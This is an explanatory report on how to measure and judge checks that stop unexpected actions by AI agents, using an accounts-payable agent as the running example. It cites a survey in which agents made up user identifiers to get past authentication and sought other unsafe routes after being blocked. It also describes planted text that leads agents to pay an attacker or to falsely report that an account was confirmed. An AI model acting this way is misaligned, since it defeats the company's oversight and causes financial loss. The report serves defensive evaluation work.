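| Basket that the trader entered | 444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on individual orders | 248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | 1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after sending it. The algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the 189 billion by then, partly because it was designed to spread the sales over the day and partly because other controls suspended many of the orders. Spreading out the sales limited the damage only because the trader cancelled in time. A monitoring team raised the alarm by email 20 minutes after the cancellation. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars, and the two regulators fined it about 62 million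 pounds in total.

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket even though the trader had misunderstood the order. The warnings stopped nothing, because the trader still believed that the basket was worth 58 million and could enter the order, override the warnings and confirm it. Asking an agent's user to approve a payment has the same weakness if the user has already read a forged invoice for it.

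One of the warnings should have been decisive, because the order was more than 4,000 times Citigroup's soft limit of 100 million dollars for a whole basket. But without the price feed, the check failed open. It displayed only a message that the total "cannot be found", which the trader could override with all the others. According to the PRA, the message was also at the bottom of the list.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the limit was 4 billion dollars by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled the entire order. It would also have caused very few false alarms, since the intended basket was worth about 1.5 percent of the limit. Citigroup introduced the block in London 11 days after the error and reduced the hard limit on each individual order from 2 billion to 250 million dollars.

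A company can set a hard block well above the amounts it normally pays and escalate unusual payments below that limit. For the accounts-payable agent, the check might hold any Northgate bill over 55,000 dollars for review and refuse any payment over 250,000. It would then refuse the finance director's 310,000-dollar tax settlement. She could still have it paid, but someone else would have to raise the limit for that one payment, through a system that the agent can't reach.

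## How action checks are measured

A company can't set a sensible limit or threshold without knowing how often its check is wrong. The check can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The check stops the action | The check allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| The action is unauthorised | Catch | Miss |
| The action is legitimate | False alarm | Correct pass |

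Someone has to decide which row an action belongs in without relying on the check's result, because a check can apply its rule correctly and still raise a false alarm.

Four measures follow from this:

```
miss rate        = misses / all unauthorised actions
false alarm rate = false alarms / all legitimate actions
precision        = catches / (catches + false alarms)
tasks completed  = tasks finished with the check running / all tasks
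```

Task completion needs its own measurement because false alarms build up over a task. If a check stops 0.4 percent of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, a task of 20 legitimate calls has a 7.7 percent chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.996²⁰). Some interrupted tasks still finish because the agent finds another way or a person approves the call.

### Four useless checks

Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are unauthorised. None of the checks below would be any use to it.

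| Check | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everything | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Allows everything | 100% | 0% | No alarms |
| Stops half the payments at random | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Stops one payment already known to be a theft | 90% | 0% | 100% |

Three of the checks have a perfect score on one measure. Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is also inadequate on its own, because the check that allows everything is right 99 percent of the time.

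If the check produces a score, each threshold for stopping an action gives a different pair of error rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unauthorised actions caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Stopping actions at random gives a straight diagonal line, so a useful check's curve has to lie above it.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unauthorised action scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. But the area covers every threshold, including ones that would stop half a company's payments, so two checks with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the threshold a company would use.

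### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are unauthorised. The company's check misses 17 percent of unauthorised actions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of authorised ones, the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode.

```
unauthorised actions caught   = 10 × 0.83          ≈ 8
legitimate actions stopped    = 99,990 × 0.004     ≈ 400
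share of alarms that are real = 8.3 / (8.3 + 400)  ≈ 2%
```

About 49 in 50 alarms are false, even though the check wrongly flags only one legitimate action in 250, because legitimate actions far outnumber unauthorised ones. Catching all 10 unauthorised actions would raise precision to only 2.4 percent.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarms have to fall to about 8.3 a day:

```
false alarm rate × 99,990 = 8.3
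false alarm rate          = 0.0083%, or about 1 in 12,000
```

That is roughly a forty-eighth of the original rate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through this problem for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. It assumes a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a system that caught both intrusions would raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms would be real.

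Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be real because studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. He found no similar experiments in computer security. The anomaly detectors whose results he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his scenario allowed.

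A check with low precision can still be worth using, since 400 phone calls can cost much less than eight large thefts. But whoever makes the calls has to be equally careful with all 400.

A company can also raise precision by checking only some kinds of action. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions are payments, and all 10 unauthorised actions are among them. If the check examines only payments, with the same error rates, it wrongly stops about 8 of the 1,990 legitimate ones, and about half of its alarms are real. But nothing checks the other 98,000 actions, so the company has to be confident that they can do little damage.

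The share of allowed actions that are legitimate is a weak measure of a check when nearly all proposed actions are legitimate, because it would be high even without the check. In the original example, it is 99.998 percent with the check and would be 99.99 percent without it.

### AgentDojo, AgentDyn and Agent-Sentry Bench

Real attacks on agents are too rare and too poorly recorded to provide most of these numbers, so researchers build test sets. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 tasks for an agent to do in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software filled with invented data.

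The banking part has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals. One task is to pay the bill in a named file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases. In each one, the software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will probably read it, such as the file with the bill. The four parts together had 629 cases in the first version, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900.

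After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated bank to see whether the bill is paid and whether any money has gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this because planted text that fooled the agent might fool the model too. They report three results:

- the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack
- the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack, with no harmful side effects
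- the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

To test an action check, researchers put it between the agent and its tools and compare the results with those of the same agent without it. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model this way on AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

The attack success rate depends on both how often the agent falls for the attack and how often the check misses it, so a low rate is hard to interpret without the unprotected agent's rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent's rules reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, so roughly 2.5 percent of the attacks that would have worked still got through (1.0/39.9). With DeepSeek-v4-pro, success fell from 6.1 to 0.8 percent, which is a lower final rate but means that about 13 percent of the attacks that would have worked still got through (0.8/6.1). The comparison is rough because the experiments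 used different sets of attacks.

AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, keeps AgentDojo's structure but makes the user tasks harder. It pairs 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals, for 560 test cases about shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo.

Every AgentDyn task also contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to read to finish. A check can therefore no longer score well by treating all outside instructions as attacks. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two filters that scan tool results for planted instructions, did not reliably distinguish the helpful instructions from the malicious ones, and the agents using them completed almost no tasks.

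Agent-Sentry Bench, by Sequeira and colleagues, is a collection of recorded runs. A run counts as legitimate if the agent completed its task and could not reach any planted text. It counts as an attack run if the attacker's goal was met. The researchers replay each run call by call and record the check's output.

| Test set | Size | What counts as an attack | What counts as success for the defence |
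|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases at first | A user task paired with planted text | The user's task is done and the attacker's goal isn't met |
| AgentDyn | 60 tasks, 560 attack cases | The same, with helpful outside instructions too | The same |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | 3,299 legitimate runs, 2,081 attack runs | A recorded run in which the attack worked | The check stops the attack run by the injected call and lets legitimate runs finish |

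Replaying recorded runs gives every version of a check the same calls. If the researchers reran the agent each time, it would take different steps, and they couldn't easily tell whether the check or the agent had changed the results. Because every recorded attack worked, the share that the check lets through is also a true miss rate, though it counts whole runs rather than individual calls.

A recorded run can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as trying again with a different account. CaMeL can't be tested on recorded runs because it writes its own program instead of judging another agent's calls. The collection also leaves out runs in which the agent read planted text and ignored it, and a company would want its check to let those runs finish.

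### How the test changes the result

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, May 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the design of the test. It examines calls and replies that pass between agents and their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Its main data set has 605 legitimate sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks such as managing calendars and searching files. The attacked sessions contain altered call arguments, altered tool replies or both.

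Zavrak gave detectors two kinds of information, metadata and content. The metadata was each tool's name, a short numerical code computed from the arguments, and the length of the reply. The content was the arguments and replies, converted into numbers that represent their meaning. Zavrak split the sessions into training and test sets in two ways, either at random or so that no task appeared in both sets. The table gives the AUROC for one type of neural network.

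| Information | Random division | No shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With the random division, a detector that used only the metadata seemed fairly good, but on new tasks it was not much better than guessing. Different tasks use different tools, so it had apparently learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. Using the content helped a great deal on new tasks, but the random division still made the detector look better than it was.

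Changing the model that reads the content changes the errors in ways that the summary scores do not show. These are the results on new tasks for XGBoost and random forest, both of which combine many decision trees.

| Method | AUROC | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 0.958 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 0.972 | 96.6% | 19.1% |

The random forest has a higher F1 score than XGBoost, although it raises almost three times as many false alarms. About 86 percent of the sessions in the data set are attacks, so false alarms hardly affect F1. If only 10 in 100,000 sessions were attacks, XGBoost would catch about 9 of them and raise about 7,100 false alarms.

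The average also hides a low detection rate for the kind of attack that matters most for payments. In one test of another neural network, the detector caught 86.9 percent of attacks that changed both the arguments and the replies, but only 36.8 percent (21 of 57) of those that changed the arguments alone. Replacing Northgate's account number with a thief's would change only the arguments.

The legitimate sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacks were on one. Zavrak found that the metadata didn't reveal which model had produced a session, but he couldn't rule out that the content did, so the detectors might partly be recognising one model's writing style. They also classify a session only after it has ended, which is useful for an audit but too late to stop a payment.

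Zavrak cites an earlier detector, trained on about 35,000 artificial records, that wrongly flagged 66.7 percent of legitimate data. At that rate, a detector would stop two out of three legitimate payments by the accounts-payable agent.

### Common faults in the tests

The most common fault in these measurements is the use of a balanced test set, with about as many bad cases as good ones. Advani tested Trajectory Guard on 1,000 good runs and 836 with artificial errors. It caught 91 percent of the faulty runs with 94 percent precision, which implies a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. If only 10 in 100,000 runs were faulty, it would catch about 9 and raise almost 4,900 false alarms, so its precision would be about 0.2 percent. A balanced set measures the two error rates well, but its precision and F1 score don't carry over to ordinary work.

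Near-duplicates across training and test data are easy to overlook. Sequeira and colleagues used several wordings of the same tasks, so they put all versions of a task in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a system trained on "pay the electricity bill" could do well on "settle the electricity bill" by remembering the first wording. A company's invoices have the same problem, since the cleaner's bill for May looks almost exactly like the one for April.

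Scores for whole runs can also differ from scores for single actions. In the Agent-Sentry tests, an attack run counts as blocked if the check stops it at the injected call or earlier, so wrongly stopping a legitimate call before the injected one also counts as a success. In its best test, the system stopped 3.6 percent of legitimate runs. The runs averaged about two checked calls each, so the false alarm rate per call would be about 1.8 percent if the errors were independent.

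Finally, many of the samples are small. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate for auto mode comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. In one Agent-Sentry test, the check allowed 4 of the shopping agent's 11 legitimate runs, or 36 percent, with an interval of about 15 to 65 percent.

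Even if a check makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. An agent that completed all 97 AgentDojo tasks could therefore still fail about 3 percent of similar ones. To show that a check's false alarm rate is below the 0.0083 percent calculated above, a company would need about 36,000 legitimate actions without a false alarm.

The test cases usually aren't independent. The 2,081 attack runs in Agent-Sentry Bench reuse at most 63 attacker goals, so they are weaker evidence than 2,081 unrelated attacks would be. Scores on a fixed set of attacks also overstate protection against an attacker who adapts to the check, so Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to let other researchers add new attacks.

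### A test for the accounts-payable agent

A company can avoid most of these faults by testing the check on its own payments before relying on it. Suppose it makes 200 payments a month and has records of the past two years' 4,800 payments.

Measurement can start by replaying past payments through the check in date order. The first 18 months are for setting the thresholds, and the last six, which contain 1,200 payments, are for testing. For each payment, the check should use the supplier table as it was on that day. Using today's table would hide false alarms that the check would have raised at the time, because it includes accounts that staff confirmed later.

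Suppose the check stops 12 of the 1,200 payments, and the suppliers confirm that all 12 were legitimate. The false alarm rate is 1 percent, with an interval from about 0.6 to 1.7 percent. That means about two unnecessary phone calls a month. If the company faces one attempted theft a year and the check catches it, only about 4 percent of alarms will be real. Holding a 48,000-dollar payment to make a phone call would still be worthwhile if the percentage were far lower.

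Replaying old payments can't test everything. People made many of them, so there may be no tool calls to compare with the rules on the order of steps. If the records contain an unnoticed theft, a check that stops it will seem to have raised a false alarm unless someone asks the supplier whether the money arrived.

In the next stage, silent running, the agent works as usual and a person still approves every payment, while the check only records whether it would have stopped or allowed each one. This tests the check on the agent's real calls and on slow databases and missing values. The approver shouldn't see the check's decision before making their own. Someone should later review every payment the check would have stopped and a random sample of those it would have allowed. Three months would cover 600 payments, and if none of them raised a false alarm, the upper limit on the false alarm rate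 would be about 0.5 percent.

Silent running says little about misses, because there may be no thefts in three months. The company therefore needs seeded test cases, payments that its own staff have made wrong on purpose. They should run in a copy of the system that isn't connected to the bank. The cases could include:

- a supplier's invoice with a changed account number
- an invoice the company has already paid
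- an amount with a misplaced decimal point
- a large bill split into smaller payments
- a payment to the right supplier for a cancelled invoice

Each bad test case should be paired with a similar legitimate one, such as a new account that someone has confirmed by phone. Otherwise a check that stopped every action would pass. To show a miss rate below 1 percent, the company would need about 300 varied bad cases without a miss. Fifty bad cases of one kind without a miss would show only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 6 percent. The company shouldn't calculate precision from these tests, because it chose how many of the cases were bad.

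The results then need a review by type of action. The 12 false alarms from the replay might break down like this:

| Type of payment | Legitimate payments | Stopped | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a listed account | 1,188 | 2 | 0.2% |
| To a supplier's changed account | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| To a new supplier | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| One-off, such as a tax settlement | 3 | 1 | 33% |

None of these groups has the overall rate of 1 percent. The company probably wants a phone call before it pays any changed account or new supplier, so it should keep those nine alarms and make the calls quick. Only the two payments to listed accounts are evidence that a threshold may be too strict. The three one-off payments are too few to support a conclusion.

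The company should break down misses in the same way. If the check catches every duplicate invoice but misses a third of the changed accounts, an average over all the seeded cases could look good even though the Northgate theft would still have a one-in-three chance of succeeding. The company should also repeat the seeded cases and a shorter silent run whenever it changes the model, the tools or the rules, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

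## Whether stopping unexpected actions prevents harm

Even a check with excellent test results stops only unexpected actions, while the company wants to avoid harm. To get from one to the other, it has to rely on four premises:

1. Every action with serious consequences passes through the check.
2. The company can state or estimate E, the set of expected actions, well enough.
3. Harmful actions fall outside E.
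4. Nothing misleads the check.

If all four premises hold, the check prevents harm. A company can fix many of the weaknesses in the first, second and fourth premises by building the check carefully. The third is harder to fix, because some harm consists entirely of actions that everyone expected.

### Effects that bypass the check

A company can route every payment through the check by giving the bank credentials only to the check. But harm can still begin earlier, when the agent reads data. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Even if the agent needs approval to send a reply, it has already read sensitive records, which could leak through another permitted route. Agent-Sentry checks only tools that change something, so it allows every read.

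Harm can also happen after the check. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in permission rules, acknowledges that it can't guarantee how an outside service behaves once the harness has authorised a request. If the check approves one payment of 48,000 dollars and a fault at the payment company sends it twice, the second payment never passes through the check.

One response is to make the check cover more actions. For an accounts-payable agent with three tools, the company can also check reads of confidential records and restrict where their contents may go. This is much harder for a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs. In either case, the company doesn't control other firms' software, so it also has to compare its bank statements with the payments it approved.

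### How accurate the expected set has to be

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a mathematical study of checks on agents, shows how much even a proof depends on the definition of expected actions. One of its example policies forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. A monitor can enforce this on every call, but the guarantee holds only if the software recognises personal data correctly. The monitor would also allow an email to someone who was put on the list by mistake.

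A user's request can also put a harmful action into E. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. A check that derived E from the request alone would let the agent delete the logs. To prevent this, the operator would need its own rule about who may delete logs.

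E doesn't have to be exact, though, if most of its errors do little harm, such as causing a needless phone call. The company can therefore define E narrowly for payments it can't recover and more broadly for actions it can undo. This works well for a firm with 50 suppliers but badly for open-ended tasks like those in AgentDyn, where narrow plans stopped much of the legitimate work.

### What Agent-Sentry leaves out

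The definition of E refers to the task, the state and the history but not to consequences, so a harmful action can belong to it. Sequeira and colleagues name three kinds of unauthorised behaviour that Agent-Sentry doesn't try to stop:

- planted text that changes only what the agent tells the user, such as a wrong summary of an email or a link to a phishing site
- jailbreaks, in which someone manipulates the model directly through the prompt
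- ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when several are open

Agent-Sentry also assumes that nobody alters the material on its way to the agent. These limits are reasonable for a research system meant to stop planted instructions, but a company that relied on Agent-Sentry alone would be exposed to all of these problems.

In general, whoever knows the model of normal can try to stay within it. But expected actions can also do harm without an attacker.

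### A supplier's changed bank details

Suppose a thief uses Northgate's hacked email account to send a convincing change-of-account form to the clerk who maintains the supplier table. The clerk replaces the account ending 2210 with the one ending 7731. A month later, the agent reads a genuine invoice for 40,000 dollars and proposes paying the account in the table. The supplier and account match, the amount fits the purchase order, and the account number comes from the company's own records. Software that compares the payment with past ones would flag the new account, but the updated table seems to explain it.

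Something similar happened in Baltimore, apparently without an AI agent. According to The Banner, a local news outlet, a fraudster submitted all the documents needed to change the bank account on file for a regular city contractor. An official said the employees involved had broken no city policies. The receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name didn't match the contractor's. A check that enforced the city's policies would presumably have allowed the payment.

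IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise at 3 billion dollars, second only to investment fraud. In this crime, fraudsters use a hacked or imitated email account to get money from a business, for example by emailing it new bank details for payments.

The company can protect itself by confirming the account through a separate channel, such as by calling the number already on file. It has to do this before the clerk updates the table, because the payments that follow will look routine.

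The bank can help with confirmation of payee, which compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that this service and warning messages may help catch redirected payments. Losses from invoice and mandate scams, which include false changes of bank details, fell to £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest since comparable records began in 2020. Today's Conveyancer reports that cases fell from 4,721 to 2,305 over the same period. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from name checks.

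A phone call won't help if the thief has replaced the number on file or has an accomplice at Northgate. Neither control helps if the payee is who the payer thinks it is but is dishonest. UK Finance calls this a malicious payee, such as a seller who takes the money and never delivers. Losses to malicious payees rose 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million, about three times the losses from redirected payments. Individuals bore most of these losses, but businesses and other non-personal customers lost £11.3 million to purchase scams. Some of the investment and romance scams in the total began years earlier, so the rise doesn't show that criminals switched to malicious payee scams because redirecting payments had become harder.

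A company can avoid some of these losses by paying only after its warehouse records a delivery. It could still lose money to suppliers that require payment in advance.

### Ordinary steps that do harm together

The accounts-payable agent might read the supplier table to find Northgate's account and later email Northgate to say that its bill has been paid. Both steps are routine, but if the agent attaches the table to the email, Northgate receives the bank details of 49 other companies. OpenAI's guide warns about combining access to sensitive data with the ability to send it outside, and recommends testing tools together as well as separately.

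*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a success rate above 90 percent for the attacks in STAC, a benchmark that builds harmful sequences from individually harmless tool calls. That rate reflects how easily the attacks misled the agents as well as how weak any defence was.

To catch such a sequence, the check must keep a record of the agent's earlier actions. It could note that the agent has read the supplier table, then hold any outgoing email that contains another company's account number. For payments, *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of a daily cap on the total sent to each recipient. The date comes from a trusted clock so that the agent can't reset the total by changing the date.

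A cap for each recipient doesn't limit the total sent to several recipients. If a harmful sequence is divided between two agents with separate histories, neither history shows the whole sequence. Rules that depend on history also need reliable provenance, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* treats as a prerequisite. And someone has to think of each harmful combination before writing a rule against it.

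*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tries to avoid that last problem. Before each action, its system compresses the evidence from the whole run into a signal that steers the agent's model to end the task if a harmful aim has become apparent. This might catch combinations that nobody has listed, but it works by influencing the model, so a company would still need a separate check.

### A false summary

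Suppose hidden text in an email makes the agent report that Northgate has confirmed its new account by phone. The finance director reads the report and pays the account ending 7731 from her own banking screen. The agent didn't propose the payment, so the check can't stop it.

This can also happen without an attacker, because a model may make up the confirmation. In another scenario from the six agencies, agents produce plausible but false outputs after partial system failures, and other agents accept those outputs as true.

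An additional control is to check the agent's reported outcome against independent records before anyone acts on it. If the agent reports a phone call, software can look for an entry by the person who made the call. If the agent reports that every invoice has been paid, software can compare that claim with the bank's records. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

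The false statement may also remain in the agent's notes and affect later work. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues point out that most systems only detect or block unsafe behaviour. They want future systems to also repair the damage, for instance by quarantining contaminated evidence and undoing unsafe changes. A company could correct the agent's notes this way, but it couldn't undo the director's payment.

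Comparing reports with records works only for claims about things that were recorded. For example, there is no log entry to compare with "This supplier seems reliable." A summary can also mislead the director even if every sentence is accurate, for instance by omitting that half of Northgate's last delivery was missing.

### A payment nobody makes

The check runs only when the agent proposes an action. If the agent misfiles Northgate's invoice, no call reaches the check and the bill stays unpaid. The company may owe a late fee, or Northgate may stop its deliveries.

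A separate program can monitor for missing actions by comparing the open invoices with the scheduled payments each morning:

```
for each open invoice:
  if it is due within 3 working days
  and no approved payment is scheduled   -> alert a person
```

This gives someone time to pay the bill. It also catches payments that the check wrongly held, because they too will be late if nobody approves them.

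The program can't find an invoice that never got from the email inbox into the company's records. Comparing purchase orders and deliveries with the recorded invoices would reveal some of the missing ones. But a tax demand has no purchase order or delivery, so the company could still miss it.

### When something misleads the check

In the six agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker can use expected actions and also make the check give the wrong result. The attacker approves payments through a compromised tool, under the procurement agent's trusted identity, without triggering an alert. The agent's privileges, which the organisation evaluated only once, at deployment, also let the attacker change contracts. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone uses to do things they aren't authorised to do themselves.

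Comparing each payment with its contract would stop payments that no contract supports, but the attacker can change the contract first and then approve a matching payment. Anomaly detection may not help much either. The agencies warn that models tuned to normal behaviour can fail to detect someone using a trusted identity until a confirmed anomaly surfaces.

The organisation can make this attack much harder by keeping the approved contracts where neither the agent nor its tools can change them. It can also require a person to approve every amendment and verify authority again at each request. The attacker could then get only payments that match genuine contracts. The check would still depend on the people who maintain the records, as it would have in Baltimore.

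An agent can also mislead a check when there is no attacker. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports results in which enforcement intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after being blocked. A check can prevent agents from using made-up identifiers by taking the identifier from the user's login session instead of from the agent.

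Some of the tasks outside the 5 percent may have failed safely, so the figure doesn't show how many ended in harm. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) is more informative because it measures safe success, unsafe success and failure separately. A company needs this distinction because a failure that leaves a bill unpaid usually costs much less than a stolen payment.

### How much harm the check prevents

The original conclusion, that the check stops harm before it happens, is too strong. A narrower version survives: the check can prevent harm that shows up as a difference between a tool call and a record that the attacker or agent can't change. A simple formula shows how much the gaps matter:

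```
share of harm prevented = a × b × c

a = share of potential harm that passes through the check
b = share of that harm that comes from actions outside E
c = share of that harm that the check catches
```

Suppose a is 90 percent, b is 60 percent and c is 95 percent. The check then prevents about 51 percent of the potential harm (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95). Catching every action outside E would raise this only to 54 percent. If the company instead requires a phone call before any account change, unconfirmed accounts fall outside E. If that raises b to 80 percent, the check prevents about 68 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a company may prevent more harm by confirming its records than by buying a more accurate judge. The formula also assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another way to do harm.

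When a harmful action does fall outside E, stopping it can work very well. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested fixed rules on a benchmark whose tools allowed actions that broke the stated policy. Agents completed more tasks with the rules, because the rules blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete correctly.

A company can also limit the harm it fails to prevent. OpenAI's guide recommends judging an agent by its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with the controls in place. For a false account in the supplier table, that harm depends on the daily cap and on how soon someone notices. With the example cap of 25,000 dollars, ten working days of unnoticed payments could cost up to 250,000 dollars. If the company asks suppliers to confirm each payment and stops paying any that haven't confirmed within two working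 days, it could lose at most about 50,000 dollars.
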